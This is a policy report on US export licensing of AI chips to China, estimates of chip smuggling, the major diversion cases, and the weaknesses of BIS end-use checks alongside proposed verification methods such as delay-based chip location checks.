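One condition on use restricts the transfer of weights of models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer those weights to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would bar it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. To enforce this, BIS would need to know which chips Alibaba had used to train each model, which can't be reliably determined from the published weights.

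### What the United States approved and what China accepted

BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 additional license applications a year. It normally keeps licensing information confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records for AI chips bound for China, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. EconoTimes lists these buyers, grouped here with their subsidiaries:

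| Chinese buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |

These entries total 572,000 chips, so other approvals must make up the remaining 307,000 or so. If all 879,000 were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 13.9 billion, more than 17 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country outside the allied group over three years.

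Some of the buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on a Pentagon list of companies it alleges have ties to the Chinese military, as CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) also points out. That list is separate from the Entity List, and being on it does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under the EAR, so the approvals did not necessarily break the January conditions. They do suggest that BIS and the Pentagon define military connections differently. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If he did, staff had less time to examine the buyers' answers about users and uses.

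Deliveries lagged well behind approvals. The published tables, dated May 11, list the chips as "Approved, not shipped." In mid-July Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August.

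The main obstacle was now the Chinese government, which had begun issuing its own import licenses case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland. James put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, more than the 75,000 Nvidia chips listed for any one buyer in the May records.

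This Chinese condition is hard to reconcile with the American one, because BIS still presumes that it will refuse sales to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. Hong Kong is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under the EAR, so chips sent there could satisfy both governments, which may be one reason so many ended up there. Reuters reported in November that around 600,000 H200s were in storage there because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Several major Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

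Nvidia's accounts seem inconsistent with a sale of 600,000 chips. Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026) reported in August that the H200's return to China had brought in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. In the following quarter, which ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation products to China. If those sales covered 600,000 chips, the average price would be $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price. Nvidia had probably not recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 was too high.

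The $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter. On November 17 Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports that the company's China business was facing heightened scrutiny in the United States at the time.

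### Do the limits follow a product or a risk?

Members of both parties in Congress opposed the sales. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly for a bill from Mast that would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. Critics objected that BIS had set the limits to fit two products it wanted to approve.

The numbers support this objection. The rule names the H200 and MI325X as examples, and the MI325X falls below the TPP limit by less than half a percent. BIS did not explain in the rule how it chose 21,000 or 6,500, or which military or surveillance uses require chips that exceed them. GAO had made a similar complaint about the computer limits of the 1990s and 2000s. BIS did explain its earlier AI chip limits, at least in part, by how much chips could help train large models, and the H200 has more than three times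 the TPP at which 3A090.a begins. It also has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, which nine months earlier the government had considered too dangerous to export without a license.

Kessler defended the change in January, saying, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security". The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best product by then, and later in 2026 Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, which is two generations newer. BIS also wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. On this view, the danger depends on how far ahead the United States is, so a fixed limit becomes needlessly strict as American chips improve.

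Which side is right depends partly on how the chips are used. If the concern is a race to build the most capable AI, the gap between the two countries matters a great deal, and selling older chips may be tolerable. Simulating a nuclear weapon, however, takes a certain amount of computing, and an H200 is just as useful for that when Americans have faster chips. The October 2022 rule cited both concerns, but Kessler's argument applies only to the first.

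Lutnick's argument about dependence has fared worse so far, because China would not let its companies import H200s in large numbers. Reuters reported that Beijing restricted the imports to reduce its reliance on US technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. James judged that the chip had arrived too late, when Chinese-made processors already dominated the market.

The administration has a good case that limits on AI chips need regular revision, which BIS promised in 2023. But if the aim is to preserve an American lead, someone has to decide how large the lead should be. The January rule has no formula for this, so exporters cannot tell from it when the limits will rise again or whether the B200 will be next.

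## Diversion of chips to China, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has counted the AI chips that reached China without a US export license. Researchers estimate the number from sellers' advertisements, court cases, customs statistics, and the gap between the number of chips made and the number in known data centers. Their central estimates range from about 100,000 chips for 2024 alone to more than a million by late 2026.

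Estimates of diverted chips use different units, but they can be compared in H100-equivalents, which measure chips by their dense 8-bit speed, much as TPP does. An A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as 2.3 to 2.5, depending on the version. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, but this is separate from diversion because it was generally legal in this period.

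### Counting sellers and cases

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first public guess in October 2023. CNAS (2023) thought that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year, and it expected larger operations later. CNAS (2025) put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000.

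The 2025 estimate relied on reporting about the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them openly. It multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. With 75 sellers, the total would be 120,000 chips if each sold 1,600, or 375,000 if each sold 5,000. The result could be too high, because sellers can advertise stock they don't have and several can list the same chips, or too low, because a company that arranges its own smuggling has no reason to advertise.

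*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines this method with a list of diversions alleged in indictments and news investigations. The listed cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI then adjusted this total for false allegations, shipments that never arrived and cases that nobody has found.

The last adjustment, for undetected smuggling, matters most. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling, with a median of about 25 percent, though a footnote gives 60 percent as the upper end. If they had found 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its assumption partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

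The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents based on the cases and 700,000 based on the seller counts. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined estimate is closer to the higher figure, even though Epoch AI gave the cases more weight, because averaging two distributions with long upper tails raises the median.

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000. Both were unproven when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, so a court ruling or a reliable inspection could change the evidence considerably.

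### Missing chips and customs records

SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, November 12, 2026) gives a larger figure. It says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits. The firm repeated the figure on December 4.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses SemiAnalysis's own model of where AI chips are made and where they go. It reports that more chips consistently leave the manufacturing countries than turn up in data centers outside China. This approach can detect chips that were never advertised for sale and that prosecutors don't know about. It can also mistake an unreported data center in Malaysia, or a warehouse of unsold servers, for smuggling. SemiAnalysis sells access to the model, so outsiders cannot easily check how it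 handles such cases.

Estimating how many chips 1.5 gigawatts could run requires assuming which chips they were. At 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, it would run about 1.2 million H100s. Nvidia rates an eight-chip B200 server at about 14.3 kilowatts, so the same power would run about 840,000 B200s, which are worth about 2 million H100s. Both totals would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts included cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives "up to 1.5 million" chips, or one kilowatt per chip.

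SemiAnalysis also uses public customs data. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

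The gap is good evidence that servers reach China through other countries, but weaker evidence of smuggling, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that need no license. Nanos and colleagues argue that many are AI servers because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each. They put the value at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At the prices Epoch AI uses for the Super Micro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents. That number would be lower if the $11 billion included many ordinary servers or if buyers paid a black-market premium.

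Customs records also miss goods that importers describe falsely. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States, but they give no figure for it.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Sellers in China |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | CNAS figure, projected forward |
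| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Alleged cases and sellers |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | About 1.2 to 2 million | Chip production and data centers |
| Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | About 620,000 | Customs records |

Epoch AI converted the CNAS estimate and the one from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The last two conversions use the assumptions above.

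Much of the difference comes from the estimates covering different periods. Epoch AI put smuggling in 2025 at 480,000 H100-equivalents. If smuggling continued at that rate, the total would reach about 1.1 million by the end of 2026, close to the low end of the SemiAnalysis range. Epoch AI also assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells than ChinaTalk does, so its total in H100-equivalents is almost 50% higher, although its count of individual chips is only about 25% higher.

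The first three estimates are also not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI reused the CNAS method for counting sales. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

### The sales chain and legal responsibility

Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that use them. Others go first to server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, then often to one of a few large distributors, and from there to resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the resellers as a diffuse network of smaller firms around the world.

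Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells servers to a small Malaysian firm, which says it is starting a local cloud business but ships them to China. The Malaysian firm has broken US law, because the EAR still apply to the servers after each sale. The distributor is liable only if it had "knowledge" of the plan, which includes being aware that diversion was highly probable. The server maker that supplied the distributor may never have heard of the Malaysian firm, and Nvidia, which supplied the chips, may know even less about the sale.

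Sellers are not allowed to protect themselves by avoiding information. BIS's guidance requires them to ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that in most of the alleged cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear business use for. That looks like a warning sign, but prosecutors still have to prove what particular people understood at the time.

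Enforcement also gets harder further down the supply chain. BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but a criminal prosecution usually depends on another country handing over the suspect. Investigators may also need that country's help to get records from the reseller, which is often the company most likely to know where the chips went.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The smallest of the three main cases is the best established. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that the Houston company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company had smuggled about $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

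According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, two other businessmen were in custody for alleged violations, and the government had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

The $160 million in the Hao Global case probably includes chips that never reached China. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from the case, the number believed to have arrived there based on the plea agreement. At $25,000 per chip, the price implied by two other cases on Epoch AI's list, $160 million would have bought 6,400 chips.

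### The Super Micro indictment

On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two other men connected to the company. Prosecutors accuse the three of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to Chinese customers but did not name Super Micro in the indictment (FDD, *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*, 2026).

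Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to an intermediary they call Company-1. They specifically trace only $510 million worth to China, all from April and May 2025, but allege that most of Company-1's servers ended up there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

Grunewald writes that a Bangkok firm, OBON, reportedly received the servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived inspectors. In July, Martindale (2026) reported in *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal* that the case now involved an Nvidia employee.

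### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Investigators want to know whether some of the chips went on to China.

The public evidence conflicts. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, which left 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but Grunewald notes that it has not said how many it found in those warehouses. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

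If Nvidia's later count is right, the total for Epoch AI's list of cases falls by 111,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40 percent. Epoch AI allowed for this by treating zero as a possible figure for Megaspeed.

The government has confirmed an investigation but has not announced a conclusion. According to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

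No charges were public as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). In mid-November, 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026) reported that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. The company said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation.

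### The congressional inquiry

Estimates of how many chips reach China illegally vary widely. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority," published by the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after the US tightened its controls. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

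Lawmakers also wanted to know whether Nvidia had interfered in the investigation. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS investigators in August 2025 and told them that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had given permission. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler reportedly told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work, reportedly at the Justice Department's request.

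On November 4, the Republican chairs of three House committees requested a briefing from Huang. They wrote again on November 12, this time also to Kessler and Nvidia's general counsel, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on November 19 about Nvidia's influence on the investigation.

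Democrats had separately asked whether Lutnick's family finances had affected his response (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Raskin, Meeks and Kamlager-Dove Probe Whether Lutnick's Family Finances Shaped*, 2026). No inquiry has confirmed this allegation, which comes from political opponents. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

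### Nvidia's account of the scale

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". An opinion article in CyberScoop replied in April 2026 that prosecutors had charged six men in three weeks with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. By October 2026 Nvidia was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* in Tom's Hardware.

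That description is defensible for Nvidia's sales but misleading for China. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but roughly a third of China's.

On December 1, members of two House committees questioned Huang for about 12 hours. According to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026), a top House Republican said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his position that little or no smuggling took place. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall".

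Huang's written statement was more guarded than the earlier denials. He wrote that "to the best of my knowledge" Megaspeed had not diverted chips, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them. Both claims are about what Nvidia knew, and much of its legal liability depends on that knowledge. Mast replied that if Huang really was unaware, this amounted to "willful blindness".

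### How investigators found the chips

None of the three main cases is known to have begun with anyone measuring a chip's performance. Commerce said it noticed suspicious activity by Megaspeed while monitoring for possible diversion, and its agents then reviewed sales records, made a visit and conducted an interview. In the Super Micro case, Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public. Fox 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline* reports that export enforcement agents worked on the Gatekeeper case with Homeland Security and the FBI.

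Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found restricted Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center tied to Alice Huang. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings that list banned Nvidia servers in China that the AI developer Moonshot rents from a drone distributor. The distributor had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

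Because the limits were based on performance, investigators who identified a chip as an H100 or a B200 could show from its specifications that sending it to China required a license. They did not have to show what model the chip had trained or how dangerous that model was, but they still had to find out who had sent the chip and what the sender knew.

Measurements of buildings and electricity helped to expose suspicious buyers. When a company buys 100 megawatts' worth of servers in a country with little data-center capacity, the purchase is suspicious whatever the TPP of each chip. Comparing purchases with capacity requires knowing who the customer is and where it claims to have installed the servers.

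By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. If Epoch AI's median detection rate is right, about three-quarters of the smuggling has gone undetected. Some of that undetected volume may show up in the customs gap and the SemiAnalysis model, but national totals do not identify buyers whom prosecutors could charge.

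## End-use checks and location verification, 2024 to 2026

BIS's oldest method of tracing exported items is to send someone to look for them. In an end-use check, a US official visits the foreign company that is buying or has bought the goods. In a pre-license check, which takes place before BIS decides on a license application, the official tries to learn whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, the official checks whether the goods are where they should be.

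### How a check works

End-use checks start with specialists who search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky transactions. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), BIS then notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges the visit through the US embassy. The officer goes to the goods' final destination, collects evidence, writes a trip report and recommends a rating. A supervisor in the United States confirms or changes the rating.

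An end-use check receives one of three ratings. A favorable rating means the buyer is using the item as the license and the regulations allow. An unfavorable rating means the officer saw signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user. An unverified rating means the officer could not complete the check because the company would not cooperate, the officer could not get into the site, or nobody could find the business or the goods.

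BIS posts export control officers to US embassies and consulates, and these officers make most of the visits. Under the Sentinel program, special agents based in the United States travel to countries the officers do not cover.

None of these officials can enter a foreign company by force. In China they also need the Chinese government's cooperation, which it first agreed to give in 1998. Beijing can stop a visit by never scheduling it, which leaves the check incomplete even if the company has nothing to hide.

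BIS can put pressure on the company. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List. This gives a Chinese company that depends on licensed imports a reason to ask its government to let the officer in. The policy has little effect on a company that buys its chips from smugglers, which is also unlikely to appear in the license and shipping records that specialists search.

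### Officers, checks and budget

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-license check, so it decides nearly all applications without a visit.

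BIS recorded 2,988 checks over fiscal 2022 and 2023, an average of 1,494 a year, and the 2025 figure is 23 percent higher than that average. In the earlier period, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations. Officers made about 88 percent of the checks in 2025. With only 11 officers that year, each would have made almost 150 visits, or about three a week. Congress has since funded more officers, so the actual workload is probably lighter. Each check covers one export transaction, so a visit to a data center with thousands of chips counts the same as a visit to a workshop with one machine tool.

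GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, an increase of $97 million, which puts the 2024 figure at around $200 million. Funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Most of the new money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent it mainly on the Russia controls and on a new office for the security of communications technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would fully close the gap.

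The size of the gap is hard to estimate because BIS has no long-term estimate of the staff it needs. It last did bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016. Commerce agreed with GAO that BIS should have such a plan, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not intend to respond further to the recommendations.

BIS prefers to cite its penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. These totals depend on a few large settlements. Cadence Design Systems alone paid BIS $95 million in 2025 for exporting chip-design software and hardware to companies on the Entity List. Such a case poses a different problem from finding servers that a small reseller has sent to China.

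### What the inspector general found

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published two critical audits of the checks in 2026. The one on China, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), found that officers carry out post-shipment verifications on less than 1 percent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. BIS managers had not ensured that the open verifications the auditors reviewed were carried out. They also did not consistently approve completed verifications on time, or use them effectively against possible violators. BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations on quality control and monitoring.

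The 1 percent figure alone doesn't show that BIS checks too few shipments. When the auditors used a similar figure for exports worldwide, BIS replied that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many, such as farm products, pose no security risk. The figure also doesn't show how many AI chip shipments officers checked, and a small sample can be enough if BIS chooses it well. The open verifications are harder to excuse, because BIS had already decided that those shipments warranted a visit.

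The other audit, from May, examined how BIS chooses which end-use checks to conduct. It covers fiscal 2022 and 2023, when BIS was trying to stop goods from reaching Russia and Belarus through third countries, much as it now tries to stop AI chips from reaching China. Eight specialists selected the checks. Most did not mention using the bureau's targeting guidelines, and one had not heard of them. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another searched up to five years back. They used manual searches and spreadsheets to go through millions of shipping records, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

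Officers made 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in those two years. They rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. The auditors examined 157, including all of the unfavorable and unverified checks and 25 favorable ones. For 111 of these, the records system lacked shipping documents or other evidence from the visit. Specialists found more documents for 79 when the auditors asked, but for seven they could not find any, not even the officer's trip report. Because the auditors examined mostly unfavorable and unverified checks, the proportion with missing evidence may differ across all checks.

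BIS often failed to act on bad results too:

| Follow-up | Cases |
|---|---|
| Unfavorable checks that led to no investigative lead | 7 of 38 |
| Unverified checks after which BIS added the company to its internal watch list promptly | 26 of 94 |
| Unverified checks after which it did so at least 60 days late | 53 of 94 |
| Unverified checks after which it had not done so at all | 15 of 94 |
| Unverified checks that put a company on the public Unverified List | 8 of 94 |

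The longest delay was 706 days. BIS added 19 companies only after the auditors asked about them. One company that was supposed to have received goods in Hong Kong did not answer BIS's request for a visit and had no premises there. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, but the specialist never nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

BIS accepted four of the six recommendations, including those on written procedures, training and better follow-up. It declined to study the cost of replacing its manual searches because it was already working on automated tools, and the auditors accepted this. It also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying a target would encourage staff to rush. The auditors asked it to reconsider, noting that BIS already sets annual targets for end-use checks.

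In its defense, BIS wrote that almost 20 percent of the Russia-related checks had not been favorable, which it took as proof that checks work. That figure includes 94 checks that officers could not complete, and only 38, under 6 percent of the total, found signs of a violation. An incomplete check is still a useful warning about a company, but it does not show where the goods are.

A 2020 audit had already found that specialists chose checks in different ways. BIS responded by writing guides, but auditors found for the 2026 report that these only explained how to enter data.

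### Ten methods and the case for private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that could be in use within about a year without many more government staff. They settled on ten, which they rated as follows:

| Method | Fact | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documentation checks | Location | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Location | Established | High | Invasive |
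| Remote video inspections | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Location | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Location | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | Location | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | User | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
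| Audits of customer checks | User | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparison of declared use with line of business | Use | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing supplied by cloud companies | Use | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The ratings are the authors' judgments, not test results. "High" means state-backed buyers, companies hiding behind shell firms and professional smugglers would all find the method difficult to evade. Only methods for checking location get that rating.

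Even in an on-site inspection, inspectors need to know which chips should be in the building, but BIS's license and export files show what a company has received over time, not what it has now. Serial numbers are also easy to copy. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment runs and, where possible, to verify a working chip's identity cryptographically.

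Video inspection is cheaper. A data center can install fixed cameras, or an employee can carry a camera while an auditor gives instructions. The operator could substitute AI-generated video, so the auditor would ask for things nobody could prepare in advance, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. The paper also cites international inspectors' failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s, partly because they concentrated on individual facilities. Inspecting a known data center would likewise not reveal a warehouse that BIS doesn't know about.

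Under a system of random return requests, BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate for inspection. If an operator that should have 1,000 chips has secretly sold 400 and BIS asks for five at random, the chance that the operator still has all five is about 0.6⁵, or 8 percent. The method is much weaker when few chips are missing. If only ten were gone, a request for five would fail to reveal it about 95 percent of the time.

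The burden on owners would be modest. At one US supercomputing center, staff already replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia chips each year because of faults. But BIS would have to build the registry, and embassies would need secure storage and people who could recognize a fake chip. Covering chips that companies resell abroad would also require help from resellers and foreign governments.

A chip's user is harder to check than its location. Exporters already collect a customer's name, address and declared owners. For high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters also use commercial databases to trace the real owners through corporate records. This can expose a shell company before a sale if the database is complete, but it does not show who takes over the chips a year later.

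An independent auditor accredited by BIS could then review whether the exporter had done these checks properly, and could also carry out inspections and video visits. No such accreditation system exists yet. The idea is appealing because the number of auditors could grow with the chip trade even if BIS's budget did not.

Private auditors would have a conflict of interest if the companies they audited also chose and paid them. BIS's rules for H200 sales already rely on independent laboratories, but a laboratory measures the chip directly. An auditor checking a customer would depend much more on documents from companies that want the sale. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods involve some trust in the exporter or the chip's owner, and they hope that combining several methods will make evasion expensive.

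### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

The method that has attracted the most attention relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time the exchange took limits how far away it can be:

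maximum distance = (round-trip time × signal speed) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. The signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, compared with about 300 for light in a vacuum, which is the maximum possible speed.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance at fiber speed | Maximum distance at light speed in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
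| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | 600 km |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 4,500 km |

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away, even on the more cautious assumption. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fiber.

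A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond could be in Hong Kong or on a congested network in Malaysia. The test can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is in China. To make the test useful, BIS would have to require owners to prove that their chips are where they should be, and treat a missing or slow reply as a reason to investigate. Under its foundry rule, BIS similarly presumes that a die is restricted until someone shows otherwise.

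The closer a data center is to the border, the faster the reply must be to rule out the other side. If a data center is 100 kilometers from China and the landmark is next to it, the reply has to arrive in under 1 millisecond, assuming signals travel at fiber speed. Every millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near high-risk places partly for this reason.

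They also list ways to cheat. An owner can delay a chip's replies to obscure its location, or use a fast private line to make it seem to be somewhere else. A private line could fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, because ordinary traffic takes detours and waits in routers. It would not defeat the strict limit in the formula, because it cannot beat the speed of light. Someone who took control of a landmark could falsify the measurements, and someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have a machine in Malaysia answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

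A more basic limitation is that this method works only when the chip is running and connected. It can't locate chips in a shipping crate or a warehouse, and diversion often happens at that stage. A smuggler can also keep the chips offline after they arrive. BIS would then know only that certain chips had never replied, and only if it had a list of the chips that should have.

Location verification is inexpensive by the industry's standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. A rudimentary version of the technology has already worked on Nvidia's H100.

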